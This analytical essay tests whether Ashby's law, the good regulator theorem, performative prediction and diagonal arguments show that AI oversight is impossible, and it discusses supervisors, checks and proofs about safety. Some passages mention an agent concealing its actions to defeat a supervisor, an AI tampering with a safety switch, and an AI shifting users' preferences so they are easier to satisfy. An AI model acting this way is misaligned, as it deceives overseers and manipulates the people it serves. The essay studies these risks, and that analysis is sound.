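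An AI system is useless if its supervisor blocks everything, but a supervisor who can either approve or block each action can do much better. Suppose an agent proposes one of nine actions, four of them harmful. Each action has a different result if approved, and nothing happens if it is blocked. If the supervisor approves the five harmless actions and blocks the others, six results are possible, none of them harmful. One bit of response is enough to prevent harm here, and would still be enough if the agent had nine billion possible actions, because any acceptable result will do.

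Ashby's own examples include regulators that use one bit of feedback at a time. In one, a selector in an old telephone exchange tries each line in turn, detects only whether it is engaged, and stops at the first free one. With ten lines, there are 1,023 patterns in which at least one is free. The selector has only ten places to stop, but it finds a free line in every case. Stopping at any given line is right for about half of the patterns, so the fourth condition fails badly.

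A block on an AI agent could be less useful than this in two ways. First, blocking may not have the same result in every case. If a supervisor stops an agent before it sends an email, nothing happens. If the supervisor stops it partway through moving a company's database, the result may depend on the stage it had reached, and each result may need its own repair. The "block" column would then contain many different outcomes, and the law would apply to it again.

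The supervisor may also not know when to block. In Ashby's game R can see which row D has chosen, so the game leaves out the problem of recognising a harmful action. An agent that conceals what it is doing can defeat a supervisor who has all the responses the law requires. This serious problem for oversight comes from missing information or insufficient skill, so a longer list of responses would not solve it.

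### Which differences count

The variety of a set depends on who is observing it and what they can tell apart, so one has to specify both. Ashby describes a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. That makes 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36.

An AI system's variety also depends on which differences we count. The 50,000-token vocabulary of the earlier example allows about 2^15,610 texts of 1,000 tokens, so a model that could write any of them has a variety of about 15,610 bits. If we sort the texts only into harmful and harmless, the variety is one bit. Premise 3 of the combined thesis, that overseers need at least as much variety as an AI and that people have less, therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides which differences to count. The simple form of the law also doesn't apply if we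 count every text on the AI's side but only good and bad results on the outcome side, because the same outcome will then appear a huge number of times in each column.

The law does limit how much detail a supervisor can determine. A supervisor who answers one yes-or-no question every ten seconds for eight hours provides at most 2,880 bits, less than a fifth of what is needed to specify one arbitrary text of 1,000 tokens. So nobody can dictate word for word what a fast agent writes by approving and rejecting alone. Ashby similarly uses the law to argue that Hitler had only one man's power of regulation, although people commonly said he had total control over Germany.

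However, Ashby also describes how a controller can do much more. The controller chooses a target, and a separate regulator handles the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome without responding to any disturbance. For example, someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees doesn't need to know about the weather. The controller needs only enough variety to choose between the targets. People use AI agents in much the same way, by giving them a goal and letting them work out the details. This works only if the agent pursues the goal it was given. Critics of AI safety doubt that it does, and the law has no bearing on whether they are right.

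In Ashby's law, the "system" that someone has to control is a source of disturbances. The law does not mention checking, so "verification" has no meaning in it. The word "model" appears only in a later theorem.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) ask what a successful regulator must be like. They assume that events in the system occur with fixed probabilities, and that the regulator may respond to each event in a fixed way or at random. The event and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.

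The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h that assigns one response to each event in the system. To prove it, suppose an optimal regulator's responses to the same event sometimes lead to outcome 1 and sometimes to outcome 2. It could then choose the response leading to the more common of the two outcomes more often. This would make the outcomes more predictable and lower their entropy, which is impossible if the regulator was already optimal. So all its responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. We can therefore keep one response for each event and drop the others, which gives us the mapping h.

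Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a mapping a model of the system. But h can assign the same response to many events, so the theorem proves much less than the state-for-state match suggested by the word "isomorphic" in the strong form that Yampolskiy quotes. If there is a "block" response that always gives the same outcome, a regulator that always blocks is optimal, and h is a constant function. That regulator counts as a model even though it ignores everything the system does. The measure of success is also odd for safety purposes, because a regulator that produces the same disaster every time has an outcome entropy of zero and is therefore optimal.

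Conant and Ashby note that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are all "unnecessarily complex", for instance because they choose at random between two equally good responses. So the theorem doesn't establish the claim in their paper's title about *every* good regulator, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They credit the mathematician John Baez and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth with noticing this in earlier blog posts.

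Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, makes two main objections to the theorem. It counts a regulator that simply copies the system's state as a model, and its proof assumes that the regulator knows that state perfectly. The second problem is easy to fix. If the regulator sees only some evidence about the state, and we judge it by expected utility (how good its results are on average) instead of entropy, then the simplest optimal regulator's response depends only on the probabilities it should assign to the possible states, given that evidence. But this shows only that the regulator behaves *as if* it had worked out these probabilities, since it might get the same responses from a lookup table.

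Wentworth then proves that a regulator must really contain a model if it meets four conditions:

- It makes optimal decisions.
- It receives information in at least two stages and has to store what it learned in the first.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can present it with so many different tasks that any difference in what it should believe about the system matters for at least one of them.

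Under these conditions, the regulator stores the equivalent of the full set of probabilities for the system's possible states. A night guard leaving a note for the day guard can write a single word if the day guard only has to decide whether to lock a certain door. If the day guard could face any question about the building, the note has to contain everything that might matter. A general-purpose AI is more like the second case, while an overseer deciding whether to approve an action is closer to the first. So the repaired theorem gives us more reason to expect an AI to contain a model of the world than to require its overseer to have a complete model of the AI.

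Virgo and colleagues instead change what "model" means. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a regulating set, which is a non-empty set of acceptable combined states of the agent and its environment that the pair never leaves once inside. For each state of the agent, an observer can treat the environment states that occur with it in this set as the ones the agent believes possible. They prove that these "beliefs" always change consistently with what the agent does and senses. The theorem covers every good regulator in their sense, including ones that are neither optimal nor simple.

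But the model can be trivial. One example is a doorstop, which has only one state and holds a door open by staying in place. Under the theorem, an observer can credit the doorstop with a belief about the door, but the belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues don't recommend taking it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with the clues. They also reject Conant and Ashby's practical advice, drawn from the 1970 theorem, that designing a regulator has to begin with building a model.

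### Does a check have to be as complex as the system?

Both results are often used to support the claim that a safety check must be at least as complex as the AI it checks. This argument requires treating the checker as a regulator. The LessWrong post *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator* does this for AI evaluations. It describes the evaluator as a regulator whose outcome should be "pass" if the AI and its test environment together have some desired property, such as a fixed bug, and "fail" if they don't.

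Suppose the rows of Ashby's table are a thousand AI systems, half of them safe, and the two columns are "pass" and "fail". Each cell contains either "right verdict" or "wrong verdict". "Right verdict" appears 500 times in each column, so the bound is 1,000/(500 × 2) = 1 outcome. Two responses are enough to get every verdict right, even for a million systems. The good regulator theorem doesn't add much either. It implies that the best evaluator's verdict is a function of which system it is evaluating, as we would expect.

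To judge from behaviour alone whether an AI is honest, an evaluator probably needs some theory of how the AI's beliefs affect what it does. That theory can still be much simpler than the AI. Neither theorem determines how much simpler, because that depends on the property being judged and the evidence available.

Checking can also be much easier when someone else has done the hard part, as in proof-carrying code. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions. If someone claims that the factors are 83 and 97, one multiplication is enough to check. For suitably chosen numbers with many hundreds of digits, no known method finds the factors on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, but checking proposed factors takes a fraction of a second. Whoever checks the answer doesn't need to be as good at factoring as whoever found it.

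Similarly, Virgo and colleagues mention that it might be much easier to prove that a particular set is a regulating set than to find the largest one. To prove this, we have to show that the set isn't empty, that all its states are acceptable, and that each state leads to one that is also in the set.

For example, suppose an AI controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. It can add up to 5 litres a minute, but at the start of each minute a float switch turns the pump off if the tank contains 90 litres or more. Take the set of all states in which the tank contains at most 100 litres, whatever the AI's internal state. If the tank contains fewer than 90 litres at the start of a minute, it will contain fewer than 95 at the end. If it contains 90 or more, the AI can't add any. So the system never leaves this set, and the tank never overflows. The switch has only two states and the proof only two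 cases, however many internal states the AI has.

This refutes the general claim that a check must be as complex as what it checks, but it doesn't show that a simple check always exists. Someone has to find the proof, and for some properties the shortest proof may be impractically long. The proof about the tank also assumes that the AI has no other way to add water and can't tamper with the switch. Assumptions like these are harder to justify for a more capable AI, which is a better argument for sophisticated oversight than either theorem provides.

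### The law in recent work on AI agents

The case for applying Ashby's law to AI is stronger when it looks at what overseers do in practice. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and to achieve them reliably. They count requisite variety among the requirements for control. They also distinguish between intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, and effective variety, which is what it will actually do, and argue that Ashby's law is about effective variety. For example, a heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard but lack effective variety because its settings never let it run at full power, or because it measures the temperature only once a year.

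This agrees with the table game, in which a column that R never chooses makes no difference. It also weakens the argument that one bit is enough. A company's safety team that has the authority to stop any agent but never uses it has one bit of intrinsic variety and zero effective variety. Deadline pressure or a heavy workload could easily cause this. One could test whether a team has effective variety by planting harmful actions among the ones it reviews and counting how many it stops.

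Chin and colleagues use the word "system" for whatever a person or group uses to achieve its goals, which puts the system on R's side of the table. They note in a footnote that Conant and Ashby use the word differently, to include the part of the environment that someone wants to influence. They also don't require people to control AI systems directly, because humanity might stay in control of the things it cares about, such as its food supply, without doing so. So their use of Ashby's law gives little support to premise 3.

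*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a science of "agent cybernetics", states the law as a theorem: a regulator R can completely control a system E only if V(R) ≥ V(E). The paper omits the condition about repeated outcomes, and without it the theorem is false. The tortoise's shell and the "block" column are both counterexamples.

Wang and colleagues apply the law mainly to the agent as a regulator of its environment. They argue that an agent needs at least as much variety as its environment, both in its possible outputs and in its internal states, to complete tasks robustly. No agent could meet this requirement if we counted every difference in the environment, because a single office contains far more distinguishable states than any computer in it. The requirement is reasonable if we count only the differences that matter for the task, and they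 recommend that agents usually work within a "compressed, task-relevant" part of their range. But an overseer may also count only the differences that matter for safety, which may be far fewer than those that matter for the task.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, turn the law into a test for human oversight of AI agents in companies. The variety of the human team, multiplied by how much its tools amplify it, must be at least as great as the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. They conclude that human oversight without such tools is bound to fail, and they present the inequality as a condition that a design either meets or does not. But whether a design meets it depends on how one counts behaviours. Practically every team fails if every distinct sequence of actions counts, while a single person with a reliable filter may pass if only the difference between permitted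 and forbidden actions counts. Their three empirical studies address other questions, such as how failures spread from one level of an organisation's AI to another and which risks the available tools cover.

Telukunta and colleagues also report an argument that relying only on an audit at a single point in time is in the "wrong variety class" for a fleet of agents that choose their own paths. The argument has some merit, because an auditor who signs off on a system in January can't respond to what it does in June. In the entropy version of the law, the sign-off carries no information about later disturbances, so it can't cancel any of them out.

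But auditors can get the table in Ashby's game changed by refusing to approve the system until its developers install a float switch or take away its access to the payment system. Such a change gives many disturbances the same harmless outcome, so it keeps working after the auditors have left. The law applies only to a regulator choosing responses within a fixed table, so it doesn't limit what designers can achieve by changing the table.

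## What does social reflexivity show about predictions and values?

Ashby's table stays the same whatever the players believe about it, whereas a prediction about a society can change the society.

The sociologist Robert Merton drew attention to this in 1948 in his work on the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false prediction that comes true because people act on it. The rumour about the failing bank is an example, and the forecast of heavy traffic is the opposite, a self-defeating prophecy. Both make it harder to test theories about society, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, because people's belief in a prediction can make a wrong theory pass a test or a right one fail.

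### Soros's theory of reflexivity

The investor George Soros built a general theory around such effects. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) states two principles. The principle of fallibility is that people's views of a situation they take part in never match it perfectly. The principle of reflexivity is that these imperfect views influence the situation through what people do.

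Soros explains this with two functions of thinking. The cognitive function is to understand the world, and the manipulative function is to change it. When both operate at once, the facts are no longer an independent test of what people think. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes, but "I love you" can affect the person who hears it, whose response can then change the speaker's feelings. In financial markets, a mistaken share price can improve the earnings it is supposed to reflect, at least for a while, because a company with overpriced shares can raise its earnings per share by issuing new ones at the inflated price.

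Soros concludes that social science can't predict as well as physics does. Repeating an experiment requires reproducing its starting conditions, but two situations that look identical from outside may contain people with very different beliefs.

The special issue also contained contributions from 18 scholars, according to INET Oxford, an economics institute. One of them, Beinhocker (2013), compares a reflexive system with a thermostat in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*. Both have a goal, perceive their surroundings and act on them, but a thermostat follows a fixed rule, while the agents in a reflexive system revise their internal models in response to events and interact in complex ways. Beinhocker thinks natural and artificial systems can meet these conditions too. He accepts Soros's pessimism about forecasting, but argues that economies have regularities stable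 enough for economists to explain and test. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, are also more hopeful than Soros about method. They blame economists for assuming away the kind of fallibility he describes, and propose mathematical models that allow for it.

In this debate, a "system" is a group of people who react to what they hear, and a "model" is a belief or forecast held by someone in that group. "Verification" means observing over time whether events match the forecast.

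Reflexivity in this sense differs from self-reference in logic, though the two are easy to confuse. Soros sees some affinity between reflexivity and the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", but he points out that self-reference stays within statements, while reflexivity connects thoughts with events. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true whoever reads it. The forecast "The motorway will be busy tomorrow" doesn't refer to itself, but if enough drivers hear it and stay away, they can make it false. Reflexivity also takes time, and a forecast may change what people do a great deal, slightly or not at all. Soros argues that the result is usually uncertainty rather than paradox.

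### A forecast that stays correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics, because any authoritative forecast would affect the economy it described. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied prices, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow.

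*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later research, gives a simple version of the argument. Let R(p) be the result if a forecaster publishes the forecast p. The published forecast is correct if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R.

Suppose that publishing a forecast of p for a candidate's vote share leads to an actual share of 0.3 + 0.4p. A forecast of 0.3 is then wrong, because it leads to a share of 0.42. But a forecast of 0.5 is exactly right even though it influences the voters, because it leads to a share of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

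This works for any response function that is continuous (has no jumps). A vote share must be between 0 and 1, so the difference between result and forecast, R(p) − p, is at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when the forecast is 1. Since the difference has no jumps, it must be exactly zero for some forecast in that range, and that forecast matches the result. Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

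If the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a candidate gets 0.6 of the vote when the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.4 otherwise, perhaps because some supporters stay at home when they expect to win. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low and any other forecast is too high, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.1. Voters could cause such a jump by trying to falsify the forecast, or just by deciding whether to go out and vote in bad weather.

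Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Suppose the vote instead falls in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.4 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. A forecast of 0.5 is then correct, but if the forecaster publishes 0.505, the vote is 0.45. A forecast half a percentage point from the correct one is therefore wrong by 5.5 points.

Palacio-Vera similarly objects that the forecaster can't find the fixed point without knowing the whole response function, including how many people will believe the forecast. He also cites a 1964 extension by the economist Kurt Rothschild, in which farmers' decisions depend on the price they expect and the market never reaches equilibrium if the public forecast is even slightly wrong. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, in his model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically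 correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

The difficulty of forecasting also depends on how people react to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, people revise their expectations after each error. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because the announcement determines what people do.

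The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert attacked Simon's proof more fundamentally. He argued that Simon had no right to use continuous variables, and that mathematics alone can't establish facts about the world, even facts about what is possible. He also argued that the proof was redundant because pollsters had already published election forecasts that came true.

Votes do come in whole numbers, so the real response function changes in steps and may have no point where forecast and result are equal. This matters little in a large electorate if the steps are small. If the result is a continuous function rounded to the nearest whole vote, the forecast at that function's fixed point is wrong by at most half a vote. Aubert's second objection is better. The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists *if* voters respond without large jumps, and only evidence about voters can show whether they do.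 His third is weaker, because we can't learn from past successes alone when to expect success, whereas the proof gives a condition for a correct forecast to exist.

### Retraining on data that a model has changed

A pollster publishes one number, but a bank or an online platform may use a machine learning model to make predictions about millions of people. Those predictions affect the data engineers use to train the next version. If a bank's model assigns someone a high risk of default, the bank may charge them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

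Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this into a mathematical framework. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, a measure of how badly it does on a data point z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, where z comes from D(θ*).

A stable model is a fixed point of retraining, which means that when engineers use it, collect the resulting data and train a new model on that data, they get the same model back.

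Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under a condition on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data react. If the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance.
- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards, which makes its minimum well defined.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

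If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, because each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

For the first election example, let θ be the forecast and let the loss be the squared error (z − θ)². Then γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The vote share is 0.3 + 0.4θ, so ε is 0.4. A pollster who starts at 0.3 and always uses the last result as the next forecast will publish 0.3, 0.42, 0.468 and 0.4872, and each error is 40% of the one before. Soros would call this negative feedback, which brings people's views and the facts closer together. The forecasts approach 0.5 but never reach it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that retraining converges only in the infinite limit, so in practice engineers stop when the updates are small enough.

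Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. For example, if the vote is 1 − θ, ε is 1 and a pollster who starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, although 0.5 would be correct. But this is a failure of retraining alone, since a pollster who moves halfway from the last forecast to the last result goes from 0.3 to 0.5 in one step.

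Beyond the threshold, finding a stable model can be hard in general. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports a proof by Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is then PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in a class of search problems with no known fast general method. If the data can jump, there may be no stable model at all. Such jumps occur in practice. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and data from Wisconsin show a jump in actual graduation rates at that cutoff.

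Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They start with a "no regret" learning algorithm, whose average loss in the long run is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. They prove that, however people react, a random choice among all the models the algorithm has produced is approximately stable, and becomes more stable the longer the algorithm runs.

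In the election with the jump, the forecaster could publish 0.499 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The vote is 0.6 after the first forecast and 0.4 after the second. The best single forecast for those results is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.0101 for the random forecasts. Switching would barely reduce the error, so the mixture is nearly stable. But each forecast is wrong by about ten percentage points. The theorem guarantees only that retraining on the results would barely improve the forecasts, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that they are accurate.

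The earlier *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) makes a similar point about calibration, which requires that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Perdomo proves that forecasters can efficiently find randomised predictions that pass a wide range of calibration tests, without assuming that people's response to predictions is continuous. He also shows that predictions can pass these tests yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. He considers only predictions that affect outcomes, not those that also affect the personal characteristics on which the model bases them.

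For example, suppose each borrower repays a loan with exactly the probability that the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 50% for everyone, half of them repay, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish those who will repay from those who won't. If the bank had predicted 100%, everyone would have repaid and every prediction would have been exactly right. The bank can't learn this from data collected while it predicts 50%.

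So a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues compare it with the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data it produces. They prove that the two models are close when ε is small, if the loss also changes at a limited rate with the data. Without that limit on the loss, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges but the only stable model has the highest possible loss on the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to predict well, which are learning, or fitting the model to people as they are, and steering, or changing people so that the model fits them.

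### When an AI system changes the values people judge it by

Steering matters for alignment because people's preferences are also a kind of data. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values people later use to evaluate it. For example, widespread contact with AI could gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own. He separates this from the problems of deciding which values an AI should follow and finding out what people want, which would remain even if values never changed.

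Großmann builds on a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll and colleagues about decision problems in which an AI's actions can change the reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. A system that learns to maximise its score in such a setting may do so either by satisfying people's present preferences or by changing those preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so they should govern how they do it. They treat preferences as changing, along with the rest of the world, as people interact with an AI. On their account, an aligned system keeps changes in preferences coherent, free of manipulation, and in line with what people would endorse on reflection.

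Much of Kanwal and Tran's evidence comes from psychology and economics. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. After choosing between two options, people often come to like the chosen one more, especially if their preference was initially weak. Kanwal and Tran also cite an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between particular pairs of people in a network, and overall cooperation rose.

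This supports the claim that preferences change, but premise 4 of the combined thesis is about values. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values such as security and benevolence, which they describe as relatively persistent. An app may change what someone wants to watch this evening without changing their view of fairness. The paper offers a framework for thinking about such influence, but it does not measure how far AI systems change people's deepest values, so premise 4 remains plausible but poorly quantified.

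The medical example also shows a problem with using surveys to check alignment. If the wording of a question affects the answer, respondents may have no exact preference to measure. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking the question in several ways and relying only on answers that stay the same.

The arithmetic of the election examples helps show how a shift in values would affect verification. Suppose an AI assistant's independence ranges from 0, where it asks before every action, to 1, where it never asks. People who live with an assistant at level a come to prefer the level 0.3 + 0.4a. Each year the developers survey the users and set the next version to the level they prefer. Starting from 0, the assistant moves to 0.3, then 0.42, then 0.468, and approaches 0.5. At 0.5, users prefer the level they already have, and every later survey confirms this.

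But before they used a more independent assistant, the same people wanted 0.3. Whether the assistant at 0.5 is aligned depends on whether their earlier or later preferences count. Someone might favor the later ones because they are based on experience, or the earlier ones because the product hadn't yet influenced them. Agreement between the assistant and its users can't settle this, since the surveys would show the same agreement if the change were harmful.

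Other responses lead to other problems. If people come to prefer whatever level they have, every level is stable, so a perfect survey result is no evidence for any particular level. If they want 0.6 when the assistant is below 0.5 and 0.4 otherwise, no level satisfies them exactly, but at 0.5 the gap is only 0.1. A developer who promised to stay within 0.15 of what users want could therefore keep that promise and verify it by survey.

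Evaluators can also detect the shift. If some people haven't yet used the assistant, a survey of users and non-users would show one group preferring 0.3 and the other something close to 0.5. Random assignment would show that the assistant caused the difference. Detecting the shift gets harder as AI use spreads, because people without the assistant still talk to people who have it, and eventually there may be hardly any non-users left to compare.

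Real values are also harder to model than these examples suggest. The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that using the same model always produces the same data. But people remember earlier versions of a product and may not return to their old preferences when developers restore an old setting. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to cases where the data depend on the whole history of models, but stability still means only that the models do about as well as any alternative on the data they helped produce.

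None of these difficulties comes from a missing algorithm. In the assistant example, a pocket calculator is enough to work out how people will respond to any level. When no level satisfies them, a better algorithm would not help, because there is no right level to find. The halting problem, by contrast, always has a right answer, which stays the same whatever people come to want. In the social case, the standard changes with what people want. Engineers could prove that an assistant will never exceed level 0.3, and the proof would remain valid after its users had come to prefer 0.5.

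## Do the three results share one mathematical core?

Premise 5 of the combined thesis, that the three results describe one limit, would be much stronger if a single theorem implied all three. Logicians have a theorem that covers the halting theorem, Gödel's theorem and several older paradoxes, and its proof is only a few lines long. The best argument for a single limit is that this theorem also extends to forecasts and regulators.

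### Lawvere's theorem

F. William Lawvere published the theorem in 1969 in the language of category theory, which describes mathematical structures through the maps between them. In his commentary on the reprint of *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 2006), he explains that he wanted to demystify Gödel's theorem by deriving it from very simple algebra. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003) restates the theorem using only sets and functions.

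Suppose three reviewers each rate all three reviewers, themselves included, as good or bad. A new list that gives each reviewer the opposite of his self-rating matches none of the three reviewers' lists, because it differs from each reviewer's list at least in his rating of himself.

In general, let f(s, t) be the value that item t assigns to item s, and let α be a map on these values that has no fixed point, so it changes every value. Define

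g(s) = α(f(s, s)).

If some item t assigned exactly the values in g, then f(s, t) would equal g(s) for every s. Taking s = t gives f(t, t) = g(t) = α(f(t, t)), so α would have a fixed point. But α has none, so no item assigns the values in g. In the reviewer example, α swaps "good" and "bad".

In the halting theorem, the items are programs, and f(s, t) records whether program t stops on the code of program s. The map α swaps "stops" and "runs forever", so g is a pattern of stopping that no program has. If a halting checker existed, the program D in Turing's proof would have this pattern, so no such checker exists.

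Gödel's theorem uses the same construction in the opposite direction. If some item assigns the values in g, then α must have a fixed point. Here the items are formulas with a blank, such as "x is even", and f(s, t) is the sentence we get by putting the code number of formula s into the blank in formula t. The map α turns a sentence into the statement that the sentence has no proof. Arithmetic contains a formula that assigns the values in g, up to provable equivalence, so α has a fixed point, which is Gödel's sentence G.

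Yanofsky also derives Rice's theorem this way. If an algorithm could decide which programs are safe, we could write a rule that replaces every safe program with a particular unsafe one, and every unsafe program with a particular safe one. But Kleene's recursion theorem, another instance of the scheme, implies that any computable rule for replacing programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. That program would have to be both safe and unsafe, so no such algorithm can exist.

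So undecidability and incompleteness share a common core. Yanofsky describes it informally as the trouble that arises when things deal with their own properties, but he also asks whether self-reference is essential, because g doesn't have to follow the diagonal. For example, D could contradict the checker about program number s on input 2s instead of input s, so the contradiction about D itself would occur on twice D's number. He leaves the question open, but in this example D still uses the checker to predict its own behavior, so a loop remains.

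The theorem also has the same order of quantifiers as Rice's theorem. Every item differs from g somewhere, but not necessarily in the same place. So even this common core doesn't provide a single case on which every checker fails.

### Forecasts that someone can contradict

Social reflexivity fits the scheme when someone can always act against the forecast. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that such a person is unpredictable in principle. If you predict that she will turn left, she finds out what you predicted and turns right. Her unpredictability doesn't depend on randomness in physics or gaps in the predictor's knowledge.

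She could learn the prediction by reading it or by working it out herself. If she reads it, the argument is an exact instance of Yanofsky's theorem. Suppose two forecasters each predict what she will do after reading the first forecaster's report on her, and what she will do after reading the second's. She does the opposite of what the report she reads predicts for that case. Each forecaster is then wrong about what she does after reading his own report. But the second can correctly predict what she will do after reading the first's report, provided he doesn't show her that prediction.

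The argument is weaker if she has to work out a secret prediction herself. Lewis and Richardson reply, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, that Scriven assumes without justification that both people have time to finish. The predictor has to calculate what she will do, which includes her calculation of his prediction, and her calculation in turn includes his. Each might have enough time if the other's calculation had a fixed length, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough time at once. If only one can finish, either he predicts her correctly or he makes no prediction for her to contradict.

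Most social reactions are less contrary than this. In the first election example, the voters' reaction has a fixed point, so the diagonal argument doesn't apply. A correct public forecast is impossible only when the reaction has no fixed point, as with the voters whose support jumps.

Deriving Brouwer's fixed point theorem from Lawvere's would not make forecasting subject to the same limit as the halting problem, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists when reactions are continuous. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) lists a 2020 text that, according to its title, gives such a derivation. A defender of unity could still argue that, if the derivation works, Lawvere's theorem underlies both the halting problem and successful forecasting.

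The scheme also doesn't cover the part of social reflexivity that matters most for values. In the example of the increasingly independent AI assistant, the users' reaction had a fixed point. The difficulty was deciding whether their earlier or later preferences should count, and a diagonal argument has no bearing on that.

### Why counting is different

Ashby's law looks related to Lawvere's theorem, because both can concern a table with too few columns. With three reviewers there are 2³ = 8 possible lists of ratings but only three columns, so at least five lists are missing. We can prove this by counting, as Ashby does, without looking at anyone's rating of himself.

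Counting even proves a weak form of undecidability. Yanofsky points out that there are only countably many Turing machines but uncountably many sets of words, so some sets have no Turing machine that recognises exactly their members. This argument doesn't identify any such set, so we need a diagonal argument or something equally specific to show that the halting problem is undecidable.

The two kinds of limit also differ in whether extra resources can remove them. If a fourth reviewer joins and gives the ratings that were missing, there are now four people to rate, and the new table is missing a different list. This happens however many reviewers we add, because 2ⁿ is always greater than n. Ashby's bound, however, disappears once the regulator has as many useful responses as there are disturbances. If the table is suitable, a regulator with nine responses to nine disturbances can produce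 the same outcome every time.

A version of Yanofsky's theorem applies directly to Ashby's table of nine rows and three columns, and it proves that some list of nine outcomes matches none of the columns. This doesn't limit the regulator, who may choose a different column for each row. The regulator is limited because no outcome appears twice in the same column, a condition that has no counterpart in Lawvere's theorem.

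### Does Chaitin's theorem connect information and proof?

In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a theorem that seems to supply the missing connection, because it is about both quantity of information and unprovability. The Kolmogorov complexity K(w) of a string of bits w is the length of the shortest program that prints w. Chaitin's theorem is that for every sound formal theory with enough arithmetic, there is a number c such that the theory can't prove K(w) > c for any string w. (A theory is sound if everything it proves is true.)

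This can be proved with a program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds one that K(w) > c for some string w, and then prints that w. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, apart from the number c. If c is a million, writing it down takes another 20 bits. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would print a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. That is impossible, so the theory has no such proof.

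There are 2^2,000,000 strings of two million bits, but fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of at most a million bits, so nearly all of these strings have a complexity above a million bits. The theory can't prove this for any of them.

Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, concludes that nobody can derive a theorem from axioms that contain less information than it does. He compares this to "ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem". If he were right, Gödel's theorem would resemble Ashby's law, with axioms in place of responses, because a theory could settle only as much as its information allowed.

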